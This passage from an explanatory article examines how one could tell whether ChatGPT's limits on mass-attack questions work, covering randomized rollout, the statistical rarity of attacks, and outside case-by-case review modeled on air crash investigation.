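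The last measurement in the table is the most ambitious and perhaps the most valuable. Because OpenAI was introducing the limits gradually, it could have chosen at random which users got them first, then compared how often people in each group went on to show signs of fixation on violence. Random selection would have ruled out most other explanations for a difference. OpenAI has not said that it ran such a comparison. Even a randomized comparison would miss anyone who took their questions to another chatbot, so a fall in warning signs on ChatGPT might only mean that some users had left.

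### Too few attacks to count

Most people would want to know whether the limits prevent attacks. A change in the number of mass killings is already hard to detect, and a change in the number of attacks by people who used ChatGPT would be even harder to detect because those attacks are much rarer.

Suppose there were four such attacks in an average year, and the limits prevented half of them. There would probably be about two the following year. But even if the limits did nothing, there would be two or fewer by chance in nearly one year out of four. Researchers would need more than ten years of data from before the limits, and as many from after, to have a good chance of detecting a drop from four to two. ChatGPT has existed for only four years, and OpenAI changes it every few months.

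A year without attacks would therefore not prove that the limits work, and OpenAI should not present it as success. A single terrible attack would not prove that they had failed either, since they may have stopped others.

Air crash investigators have a similar problem. Crashes are too rare for statistics to reveal every fault in time, so investigators examine each one in detail. OpenAI could let outside experts do the same whenever an attacker turns out to have used ChatGPT. With the full conversation, the experts could establish whether ChatGPT had kept to the mass-attack limits, whether it had correctly estimated the user's age, and whether anyone at OpenAI had seen a warning. They could not be certain whether a different answer would have prevented the attack, but they could find a broken safeguard after one case instead of waiting ten years for a trend.
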